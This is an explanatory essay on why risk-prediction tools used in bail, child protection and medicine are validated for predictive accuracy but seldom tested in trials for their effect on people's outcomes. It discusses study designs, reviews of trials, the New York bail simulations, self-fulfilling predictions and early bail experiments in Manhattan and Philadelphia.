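# Why Risk-Prediction Tools in Use Are Rarely Tested for Their Effect on Outcomes

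## What it means to test a risk tool's effect, and how few tests exist

A risk tool is a statistical or machine-learning system that scores a person, case or place by the predicted chance of a bad outcome, to inform a decision. Judges see such scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial, child protection workers when they decide which reports to investigate, and hospital staff when they decide which patient to look at next. Police forces use risk tools to choose where to patrol, and schools use them to identify pupils who may drop out. Over 60 percent of the US population lived in places where courts used risk tools for pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

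The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in a number of US states and counties use, is a simple example. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR (a group that advises courts on pretrial reform), says the tool uses nine facts about an arrested person, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. Each fact is worth a number of points. Four of the facts go into a 1-to-6 score for the chance of missing a court date, seven into a 1-to-6 score for the chance of a new arrest, and five into a yes-or-no "violence flag". Each local court system writes a table in advance that matches scores to release conditions. The judge sees the result but can ignore it. A user's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is called an override.

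### Prediction, decision, outcome

There are three separate questions about a risk score: whether it predicts what people go on to do, whether judges decide differently when they see it, and whether those different decisions lead more people to turn up in court or stay out of trouble. A good answer to one does not settle the others. Liu and colleagues build their framework on the same separation, and write that most deployed systems rest on models benchmarked for accuracy, "without accountability mechanisms for achieving beneficial outcomes in deployment".

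Validating a risk tool means checking how well its scores predict outcomes in recorded data. An outcome evaluation tests whether using the tool changed results for people, compared with not using it. The two are easy to confuse because "validated" sounds as if the tool has been shown to work. APPR, for example, lists using a "validated" assessment among the elements of its reform programme. For AI systems in general, the counterpart of validation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score a system before or apart from real use. Developers also use benchmarks for AI safety measures, which are safeguards, training methods, monitors or rules meant to reduce harm from an AI system.

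A short formula connects the questions about decisions and outcomes:

**average effect of the tool = share of decisions it changes × average effect of those changes on the outcome**

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the tool affects people only through the decision. Cases in which the decision stays the same then contribute nothing, so the whole effect comes from the cases in which it changes. The assumption would fail if, say, a high score in the file led jail staff to treat someone more harshly even though the judge would have made the same ruling without the tool.

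Wang and Baiocchi also assume that nobody rejects an option just because the tool recommended it. The formula above holds without that assumption, but measuring its parts requires it. A judge decides each case only once, with the score or without it, so researchers can't observe which decisions the score changed. Instead, they compare how often judges' decisions match the recommendation with and without the score. If the score leads some judges to follow the recommendation and others to reject it, the difference between those two rates understates the share of decisions that changed.

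### A thousand invented cases

Suppose a county handles 1,000 arrested people a year, and 200 of them miss a court date. Its judges can release people with or without supervision, which means regular check-ins with an officer. A new tool marks 250 of the 1,000 as high risk and recommends supervision for them. Researchers validate the tool on the county's old records and find that it predicts well. Of the 250 high-risk people, 150 (60 percent) missed court, compared with 50 of the other 750 (about 7 percent).

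Now the judges start to see the scores. In 900 cases the recommendation matches what the judge would have done anyway, as expected, since judges can also read a criminal record. In the other 100 cases the judges override the tool 60 times and follow it 40 times, each time ordering supervision for someone they would otherwise have released without it. The tool has therefore changed 4 percent of decisions.

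The tool can change outcomes only for those 40 people. If they are typical of the high-risk group, about 24 of them would have missed court on plain release, so the tool can prevent at most 24 missed court dates per 1,000 people. It will probably prevent fewer, since a check-in does little for someone who has no car or can't leave a shift. The tool's effect depends on how many of the 40 are responsive cases, meaning cases in which a different decision would have led to a different outcome.

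| After the judges see the scores | Share of decisions changed | Average effect of a change on missed dates | Missed dates per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They override every recommendation they disagree with | 0% | none to measure | 200 |
| They change 40 decisions, and no case is responsive | 4% | 0 | 200 |
| They change 40 decisions; supervision gets 10 people to court | 4% | 25 points fewer | 190 |
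| They change 40 decisions; supervision gets 10 people to court and makes 10 others miss it | 4% | 0 | 200 |

The tool is equally accurate in all four rows. It has no average effect in three of them, although in the last of those three, 20 people's outcomes changed and the changes cancelled out.

A study could easily miss the benefit shown in the table. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the county showed judges the scores for a random half of its 1,000 cases, its power to detect a fall from 20 percent to 19 percent would be about 7 percent at the usual threshold for significance. The study would probably produce a null result, meaning no statistically detectable effect. The county would need roughly 49,000 cases to reach 80 percent power. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a tool is useless.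 Wang and Baiocchi add that a null result sometimes reflects an unhelpful way of delivering the assistance rather than a fault in the assistance itself.

Users sometimes ignore a tool in practice, as in the row where judges change nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomized which job-centre caseworkers had access to a tool suggesting the best programme for each unemployed person. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues point out that even a tool with perfect predictions changes nothing if its users ignore it, and that a weak predictor could in principle improve outcomes by increasing oversight or making decisions more consistent.

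### The study designs

Validation is the cheapest kind of study because it needs only old records, but those records can be misleading. A tool said to predict "new crime" usually predicts new arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on who commits offences. Records also lack the outcomes that earlier decisions prevented. They don't show whether applicants a bank turned down would have repaid, or whether a person held in jail would have skipped a court date. Liu and colleagues call the first problem label bias and the second selective labels. Because of these problems, even a validation study's estimate of accuracy can be wrong.

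In a randomized trial, chance decides which cases, workers or sites get the tool. The groups then differ on average only in whether they have it, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) notes that evaluators can also randomize when people get access, or who gets training and encouragement to use a tool that is open to everyone. The main danger is that the tool also affects the comparison group. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to think differently about the other half. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A*, part of the government's evaluation manual, also warns that participants in social programmes usually know which group they are in, and that results obtained under uniform conditions may not hold elsewhere.

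Where nobody randomized, researchers look for a quasi-experiment, a study that uses a cutoff, a rollout date or an administrative accident in place of randomization. The simplest is a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. Better versions also check whether an existing trend changed at that date. The comparison is misleading when something else changed at the same time, as usually happens with risk tools. APPR itself claims that using the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements" is associated with better outcomes, which leaves open how much of the improvement is due to the tool.

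Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. If missed court dates fell by 5 points in the counties that adopted a tool and by 3 points in similar counties that did not, the estimated effect is a 2-point reduction. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both sets of counties equally, but not of anything that happened only in the adopting counties, such as the arrival of a new prosecutor. It also assumes that the two sets would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the tool was adopted, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterward.

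Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose that everyone with a score of 70 or more out of 100 gets supervision and everyone below gets none. People at 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, and J-PAL's *Impact evaluation methods* (J-PAL is a research centre known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes) describes which side of the cutoff they land on as having a "random" element. Comparing their outcomes therefore shows the effect of supervision, but only for people near the cutoff, and the result is unreliable if staff can nudge scores across it. People sometimes take the result to answer a broader question than it does. To learn whether it is better off with the tool than without it, a county has to compare itself with a county, or a period, in which judges had no scores.

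### How many such studies there are

According to the UK guidance, few impact evaluations of AI in government exist so far because AI is new. Two reviews from 2026 quantify the shortage, though neither directly counts the risk tools in use that have been tested for their effect on outcomes.

Wang and Baiocchi searched for randomized trials of algorithm-assisted human decisions in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found 274 trials in 246 papers. Of these trials, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, and 68 took place in real settings. Medicine was the subject of 149 trials, 62 used abstract tasks with no particular field of application, and the remaining 63 covered all other fields, including courts, child protection, lending and hiring.

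They used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to search for papers, screen them and do a first extraction of the data. Wang then checked the 289 papers that Elicit had included, removed 43, and corrected many of the extracted entries, including 95 for trial design but only 6 for type of setting and 17 for field. The split between laboratory and real settings is therefore probably accurate. The total is less certain, because Wang checked only the papers Elicit had included, so any trial it wrongly screened out would be missing.

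The bigger limitation for present purposes is what counted as a trial. To get in, a study had to measure the accuracy, speed or fairness of decisions, or the users' trust in the algorithm. It did not have to measure what happened to the people the decisions were about. Some of the 68 real-world trials are therefore not outcome evaluations, while a trial that recorded nothing except deaths would not have qualified. Twenty-one of the 274 turned out not to be randomized at all: participants did a task without the algorithm and then again with it. Only 51 looked at whether the effect changes as users get used to the tool. The trials also tend to be small. The median number of decision-makers was 89 and the median number of decisions per person was 28, and a trial with both of those numbers would record about 2,500 decisions, a twentieth of what the invented county needs. (Laboratory studies can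 get away with this more easily, since they mostly look for effects on the accuracy of answers, which may be much larger.)

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI-enabled medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. For 28 of the 34, the trial's main measure was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for health. Three trials had a patient-centred main outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Most of the 34 registered trials were observational rather than randomized.

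The census counts devices, many of which are not risk tools. Radiology accounts for 78 percent of them, and much imaging software helps to read or measure a picture without scoring anyone's future risk. Nobody would expect a mortality trial for each one. The method also misses some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in the FDA's summary documents and publications through automated searches, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university team ran years after clearance. Still, the true number of devices with a patient-centred trial would have to be more than 40 times the number they found to reach even a tenth of the total. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the shortage of trials on commercial incentives and on clearance rules that require little more evidence.

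Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated from a random sample that researchers published about 148,000 articles developing such models between 1995 and 2020, and about 36,000 that checked a model on a new population or period. Extrapolating to 1950–2024, they put the number of development articles at nearly 250,000. Many of these models never reached a clinic, so these counts reflect research activity more than clinical practice. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a review of scores that estimate how long patients have left, covers 77 models and 106 studies from 31 countries. It found many validations, concentrated on a small group of models, but no studies of what happened when doctors used a model.

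## The case that a tool need only predict accurately

One response to this shortage is that it matters less than it seems. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a good forecast and nothing else. They already know that umbrellas keep people dry, and carrying one won't change the weather. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues used this example in a 2015 article to split the value of any action into two parts:

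**gain from acting = direct gain, given the outcome + gain from changing the outcome**

Estimating the direct benefit of carrying an umbrella takes a prediction of whether it will rain. Evidence about cause and effect would be needed to estimate any benefit from changing the outcome, but carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. If most public decisions are like this, an agency needs little evidence beyond a validation study.

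There is also good reason to think people forecast badly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, report that New York City judges jailed about 10 percent of defendants who posed close to zero risk, and released nearly half of some groups whose predicted risk was as high as four in five. In a separate analysis of 758,027 New York decisions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That estimate doesn't imply that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate, as the article claims. A tool that ranks people better should let an agency do more good with the same number of inspectors or hospital beds. Software also applies the same rule to every case, whereas a social programme that worked in a small pilot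 often gets worse when ordinary staff run it widely.

Waiting for a trial of a tool can also do harm. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that New York's bail tool could keep 1,000 people a year out of jail, where the average stay is 115 days. If they are right, a year's delay means those people spend a total of about 315 years in jail. Nobody tested unaided judges in a trial before letting them decide, so requiring one only for the tool favours the status quo.

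### Who acts on this view

Developers and their supporters rely heavily on validation. According to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*, researchers built the PSA from about 750,000 cases and validated it on another 500,000. APPR advises courts to validate the tool locally before using it, or after a year if they can't do so earlier, and to revalidate it every few years. In *PSA Research*, APPR cites the consistency of the validation studies as a reason for practitioners to "have confidence" that the PSA, combined with professional judgment, can improve decisions. APPR also concedes that the studies of the tool's use "have not isolated the impact of the PSA".

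These studies usually measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PSA's AUCs in APPR's summary run from 0.55 to 0.68, which APPR describes as "fair" to "good". That is not very accurate, but people with the lowest and highest scores had very different outcomes. In New Jersey, 9 percent of released people with the lowest score for new arrests faced a new charge before trial, compared with 53 percent of those with the highest.

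Agencies adopt tools on similar evidence. New York spent five years and $2.7 million on its tool, and the early data in the news article *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* measured how well the tool's recommendations matched people's likelihood of coming to court. In medicine, a model is generally written into a care protocol because it predicts accurately, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

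Economists who use historical data to estimate what a tool could achieve don't necessarily conclude that agencies can skip trials. Ludwig and colleagues, for example, say their figures are a reason to develop and test more algorithms, not to start using them everywhere.

### The bail simulation

The best-known estimate comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). Soon after an arrest, a New York City judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the city's records of released defendants, using facts such as the charge and the criminal record, and then simulated its decisions in other cases. The difficulty was that the records hold no outcomes for defendants who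 were jailed, a problem known as selective labels.

The researchers got around part of this difficulty by using differences between judges. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose that lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75 (these numbers are invented). The outcomes of the 85 people released by the lenient judges are all recorded, so the researchers don't have to guess any. They treat the ten with the highest predicted risk as if they had been jailed, which leaves 75 released, as under the strict judges. If fewer of these 75 missed court than of the 75 released by the strict judges, then jailing by predicted risk worked better than the strict judges' decisions.

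This comparison only covers adding people to the lenient judges' jail list. A model in full control would also release some people whom judges jailed. To simulate that, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They found that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. ("Crime" in these headline figures means missed court dates.)

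They also considered whether the model did well only by neglecting other things judges care about. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

These are large gains for a change that requires no new jails or staff. But they come from replacing the judge, and the tools courts use leave the decision with the judge.

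### Benefit per public dollar

Ludwig and colleagues, writing in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), converted the simulation into money. Their measure is the marginal value of public funds:

**benefit to the people affected ÷ (up-front cost to government − savings to government)**

When a policy benefits people and saves the government more than it costs, economists call the ratio infinite.

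The calculation starts with 20,000 first hearings a year. If judges release half of the defendants, 10,000 go to jail. The simulation implies that the algorithm could cut this by about 40 percent, or 4,000 people. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges who see the algorithm's advice will achieve a quarter of that, or 1,000. Each avoided stay saves the city 115 days × $1,500 × 20 percent = $34,500, because most jail costs don't fall when one person leaves. The total saving is $34.5 million a year, against an assumed $4 million to build the tool:

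**($3.2 million + benefit to the public) ÷ ($4 million − $34.5 million) = infinite**

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hearings per year | 20,000 | No source given |
| Share of defendants released | 50% | Assumption |
| Cut in jailing if the algorithm decides | 40% | Simulation on old records |
| Share of that cut achieved by judges | One quarter | Assumption |
| Average jail stay | 115 days | News report |
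| Average cost of a day in jail | $1,500 | City comptroller |
| Share of that cost saved | 20% | Estimate for criminal justice in general |
| Gain to each person kept out of jail | $3,200 | Earlier studies of the value of freedom and of lost earnings |
| Benefit to the wider public | Zero or more | Assumption |
| Cost of the tool | $4 million | News report of $2.7 million, plus about half |

The conclusion holds even with large errors in most of these inputs. If a jail stay costs $34,500, the tool would pay for itself by keeping about 116 people a year out of jail, which is 3 percent of the number the simulation predicted. Ludwig and colleagues also make the very cautious assumption that the city has to rebuild the tool every year.

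The argument is weakest on how judges respond to the tool's advice. On recent data, New York's old tool would have recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants. The new one recommends it for about 84 percent of each group. Ludwig and colleagues argue that such a big increase makes it reasonable to expect actual releases to rise by 5 percentage points. They may well be right, but they are inferring a change in decisions from a change in advice, and the formal evaluation was still under way when they wrote. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped the city build the new tool.

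The paper finds infinite values in three other cases. The estimates for two of them, workplace safety inspections and tests for heart attacks, again rest on simulations. The estimated saving on heart tests is $4.8 billion a year for Medicare patients alone, if doctors follow the algorithm. The third case, placing college students in remedial or college-level courses, rests on a randomized trial and is the only one of the four that draws on measured effects of using the tool. The algorithm cost $140 per student, and saved the government $230 and the student $150.

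### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Selective labels can bias a model and its validation study in the same way. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 50 who have a relative in the courtroom, and 10 of them (20 percent) miss court. Half of the other 50 would have missed court too, but they are in jail. A model trained on the outcomes of those released gives all 100 people a risk of 20 percent, when the true figure is 35 percent. A validation study that uses the same outcomes will find the 20 percent estimate accurate.

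A validation study can leave out many people. The PSA validation in Fulton County, Georgia, covered only people released from jail before their cases ended. The county detained another 13,965 people throughout the pretrial period, and nearly 40 percent of them had one of the two lowest scores for missing court. The study has no outcomes for these low-scoring detainees, who are the people a tool would be most likely to get released.

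Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes, as in the bail simulation, but not for the kinds of people whom every judge jails. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York to correct predictions for these missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms were more accurate and eliminated racial discrimination as the researchers define it. So selective labels distort ordinary predictions enough to matter, but researchers can correct some of the distortion without running a trial.

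### Scores that people ignore or misuse

No such correction exists for the behaviour of users, because old records contain no decisions made with the new score. Ludwig and colleagues accept that compliance "can't be known until the algorithm is actually deployed". In Kentucky, for instance, releases rose after the state moved to risk-based decisions, then fell back nearly to their old level, apparently because judges overrode the tool.

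Users can also do worse with a score than without one. Ludwig and colleagues mention people who misjudge where they know better than the algorithm, and who depart from good advice because of an irrelevant detail. Liu and colleagues warn that the Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system that flagged 18 percent of all patients, could cause alert fatigue. But a judge hears arguments in court and a doctor sees the patient, so some overrides will improve on the tool's advice. An agency can't tell from the tool's accuracy alone whether helpful or harmful overrides will be more common.

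### Predictions that make themselves true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, that a tool can harm people while its measured accuracy rises. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped most.

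They give no survival figures, so these are invented. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Radiotherapy raises survival from 30 percent to 50 percent in patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference in those with slow-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Total deaths | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 | 0.60 |
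| Only slow-growing tumours (with the model) | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. If the hospital had instead been treating nobody and began to treat the fast-growing tumours, it would save 20 lives and the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Someone who monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the good one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that the monitoring plans of the FDA and its European counterpart focus mostly on predictive performance.

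A check of calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match what happens, would do better, because the model predicted 50 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and the hospital now observes 30 percent. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. Such a model has therefore had no effect on outcomes.

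Their proofs cover a simple setting: one yes-or-no fact about each patient, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Their simulations in this setting produced harmful policies with rising AUCs, even though the treatment effects were not extreme. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, but the conditions for it exist. Doctors use the Manchester score, for example, to avoid overtreating lung cancer patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review, describes how a similar rule for an intensive form of life support could exclude stem-cell transplant patients. If the technology later improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would be receiving it.

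### When validation might be enough

Validation is good at ruling out tools that predict poorly. A tool with an AUC near 0.5 can direct help to the right people only by luck, although it might still make decisions more consistent. Validation can also show which of two tools ranks people better on the same records, or whether a tool treats groups differently. In Kentucky, researchers found that the PSA gave Black defendants lower risk scores than white defendants who missed court at the same rate.

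Accurate prediction could be enough by itself where a decision resembles choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a court automatically sends text reminders to released people above a certain risk score. It has trial evidence that reminders work for people at every level of risk, and attendance records from before the reminders began. That court could reasonably switch to a more accurate score based on validation alone. The evidence about the reminders matters as much as the score's accuracy, because the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit most from help.

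Bail decisions are only partly like the decision to carry an umbrella. We know without an experiment that jail stops people from skipping court, and lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would jail, which supplies some of the missing outcomes. However, jail also affects people's later earnings, which a score for missed court dates leaves out. The judge also still makes the decision, so the size of any benefit depends on how judges respond to a score they did not have when they made the decisions in the old records.

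## The case for experiments, and two objections to it

If the value of a bail tool depends on how judges respond to it, a court can measure that value by giving the tool to some judges and not to others, and comparing what happens to the defendants. On one view, every agency should run an experiment like this before it relies on a tool that affects people's liberty, health or family life. Before a company can sell a new heart drug, it has to show in trials that patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't, however promising the chemistry looks. A risk score can help keep someone in jail or take a child from its parents, so it seems odd to require less evidence for it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point when they call for a "more intervention-oriented approach" to building and using such systems.

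An experiment can also show directly whether judges are jailing people who would have come back for trial, which ordinary court records can't. The criminologist Don Gottfredson made this point in 1984, in a preface to the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, a report on an experiment in Philadelphia.

### Two early bail experiments

Courts allowed experiments with bail long before anyone used machine learning to set it. In the early 1960s the Vera Foundation, a New York charity, started the Manhattan Bail Project to help defendants who were too poor to pay bail. Its staff interviewed people after arrest and gave them points for things like work history, family ties and criminal record. Those who scored well enough qualified for a recommendation that the judge release them without bail. For the experiment, Vera sent the judge its recommendations for some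 of these people and withheld them for a control group.

Friedman (1976) reports that this "controlled experiment" demonstrated the project's initial success. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Bail on a Scientific Footing* reports that courts released more than 3,500 people on Vera's recommendation over three years, and only about 60 failed to appear for reasons within their control. That rate, less than 2 percent, is weak evidence by itself because Vera had picked these people as good risks. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Innovation and Impact* reports that President Johnson credited the project as the basis for the federal Bail Reform Act of 1966.

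The success didn't last. Friedman describes how New York's probation office took over the work and gave low priority to checking what defendants told it, and how judges increasingly disregarded its recommendations.

Philadelphia's Municipal Court tested something closer to a modern risk tool. Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1984) worked with the court's judges to design a grid with 15 levels of charge severity and five levels of risk. Court staff calculated the risk level by adding up points for facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests. Each of the grid's 75 boxes held a suggested decision, from release on a promise to return up to bail of several thousand dollars. Judges could depart from the suggestion, but the court asked them to note a reason.

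The easiest test would have been to give every judge the grid on the same day and compare cases before and after. The researchers, Goldkamp and Gottfredson, already had the "before" data from an earlier study. But they saw that the court would have committed itself to the grid before knowing what it did, and that if missed court dates had then fallen, nobody could have told whether the grid was the reason. The city was in the middle of a long lawsuit over jail overcrowding, and a crime wave, a new sentencing law or press coverage could also have changed the results. With randomization, both groups of judges work during the same months, so outside events should affect missed court dates in both groups about equally. The court's president judge came to understand the problem well, and the researchers chose an experiment partly because he insisted on one.

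The researchers randomly selected 16 of the court's 22 judges, eight to use the grid and eight to set bail as usual. They randomized judges rather than cases because a judge who had used the grid in one case could hardly forget it in the next. Each judge contributed 20 cases at each of six charge levels, for a total of 1,920 cases collected over 14 months. The researchers then followed released defendants for up to 90 days.

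| Result | Judges with the grid | Judges without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants released with no cash to pay | 44% | 44% |
| Width of the range holding the middle half of bail amounts, most serious felonies | $3,650 | $9,350 |
| Variation in bail amounts explained by risk level, beyond charge severity | 6% | 6% |
| Released defendants who deliberately missed court | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| Released defendants arrested again | 9.8% | 10.8% |

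The grid made bail more consistent. Across all charges, the variance of bail amounts was about half as large among the judges who used it. But the grid had no detectable effect on missed court dates or new arrests. More surprisingly, the judges who saw the risk levels gave risk no more weight than the other judges did. So the experiment supports the grid as a way to set similar bail for similar people, but gives little reason to think that the risk predictions had any effect. The court adopted the grid for all its judges in spring 1982.

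These results are less certain than 1,920 cases might suggest. Goldkamp and Gottfredson left one of the eight grid judges out of the analysis because they doubted how much that judge had been able to use the grid. Dropping a judge for that reason loses some of the benefit of drawing lots, since the remaining seven may differ from the eight in the comparison group. Rates of missed court dates also varied widely between judges, from 8 to 19 percent among the grid judges and from 6 to 19 percent among the others. A rough calculation from the 15 judges' individual rates gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 percentage points fewer missed dates with the grid to about 6 points more, a range that includes both a useful benefit and a serious harm.

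Courts still sometimes agree to such tests. Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a randomized trial of the PSA. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*.

### Tools that may be wrong whatever a trial shows

Some critics think a good trial result wouldn't be enough to justify many of these tools. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed version of this argument. It criticizes any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and helps make decisions about that person based on the prediction. This covers most of the tools discussed so far, but not software that predicts where crime will happen, because its decisions are about places.

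Wang and colleagues call such systems "presumptively illegitimate". On this view, developers should have to justify a tool before an agency uses it, whereas at present campaigners have to show that it does harm. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write instead that the problems cause this kind of decision-making to "fail on its own terms". Developers sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues argue that a legitimate tool must, at a minimum, be all three.

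To find examples, they went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a large machine-learning conference, and prediction contests on the data science site Kaggle. They found 47 possible applications and chose eight for close study because the decisions were important, the tools were widespread and still in use, and there was enough documentation. The eight cover bail, child protection, hiring, school dropout, credit, suicide prevention, medical need and life insurance.

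They then looked for evidence of seven problems in each of the eight tools. They found some for all 56 combinations of tool and problem, but in 34 of them, including all seven for the life insurance tool, the evidence was only partial, meaning that it came from a similar tool or from their own analysis. The study shows that the problems aren't limited to courts, but it can't show how common they are across all tools, because newspapers tend to cover controversial ones and the researchers chose the seven problems while they were studying the cases.

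Wang and colleagues also disagree with Kleinberg and Ludwig's claim that many public decisions resemble the choice to carry an umbrella, and say they found no case in which prediction alone was enough to choose the best action. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example was to predict which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement and give those operations to other people. They estimated that withholding surgery from the riskiest 10 percent would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. So the prediction would have been wrong for about four in five of the people who lost their place. The proposal also doesn't account for how much each patient would have gained from the surgery.

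A trial could settle some of the seven criticisms, at least for a particular tool in a particular place.

| Criticism | What a trial could show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Whether outcomes improve when people use the tool | Little, for the people and period studied |
| The tool predicts a stand-in, such as arrests instead of crimes | Effects on other outcomes, if researchers measure them | Effects on things nobody records, such as undetected crime |
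| The tool learned from different people or places | Effects on local people | Effects after the local population changes |
| People's lives are hard to predict | Whether a weak predictor still does some good | Whether it is fair to give people with the same true risk different scores |
| The tool works less well for some groups | Effects on each group, in a large enough trial | Which definition of fairness to use |
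| People can't effectively challenge a score | How often appeals succeed and what they cost | Whether people have a right to an explanation |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Gaming that happens during the trial | Gaming that develops later |

A trial can't settle what counts as fair, however much outcome data it collects. If two groups miss court at different rates, a tool whose percentages are right for both groups can't also wrongly flag the same share of each. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

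Some effects also appear only when everyone uses a tool. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that grants teenagers driving licences based on their predicted accident risk. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and house prices there rise. A trial with a few hundred teenagers would miss this, because hardly any families would move house for it.

The obvious reply is that unaided human decisions have many of the same faults. Judges also use arrest records to guess what a defendant will do, often without giving reasons the defendant can challenge. Before the Philadelphia experiment, Goldkamp and Gottfredson found that the factors behind the city's judges' bail decisions had little to do with who later missed court or was arrested again. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and add that officials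 rarely test ordinary bureaucratic rules either.

They still see a difference between people and tools, because people can argue about values while making decisions, whereas a tool applies one fixed idea of fairness to everyone. That is a reasonable worry about a score that hundreds of courts share. But Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no tool, is seriously harmful too. To find out, an agency has to compare the tool with the alternative. Their criticisms are therefore mostly reasons to ask for more than a trial. Someone who thinks that a defendant has a right to understand and contest a score can still reject a tool that did well in a trial.

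### Whether trials teach much

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, raises a different doubt in her essay "Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World". According to Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, she argues that most randomized trials of new criminal justice programmes find little effect, and that the few promising programmes rarely succeed when other researchers test them elsewhere. She thinks this is because social life is complicated and resists change, so problems return whatever a reformer tries. Her argument could apply to risk tools too. A better score may get someone out of jail before trial, but it doesn't change their job, their debts or their unreliable car.

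Plenty of evidence supports her. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, an essay by a researcher who has run large trials and worked on the federal budget, cites a review of ten randomized trials of large federal social programmes. Nine found weak or no positive effects and one found modest benefits. Forty years ago the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. More recent trials have found little or no effect even for programmes that experts considered the best available, including an expansion of nurse home visits to new mothers in South Carolina.

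*The Hubris of Social Scientists* accepts Stevenson's facts but disputes her explanation. Most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2 percent of the drugs that academics study in preclinical work ever go on sale. Social programmes also rely on old ideas, so we should expect today's reforms to bring modest improvements at best. The Romans, for example, already knew that street lighting might reduce crime. Modest improvements are hard to detect, and two studies that found that health insurance reduces deaths used samples of more than 4 million and nearly 9 million people. The essay concludes that researchers should put less effort into trials and more into comparing what different places have done.

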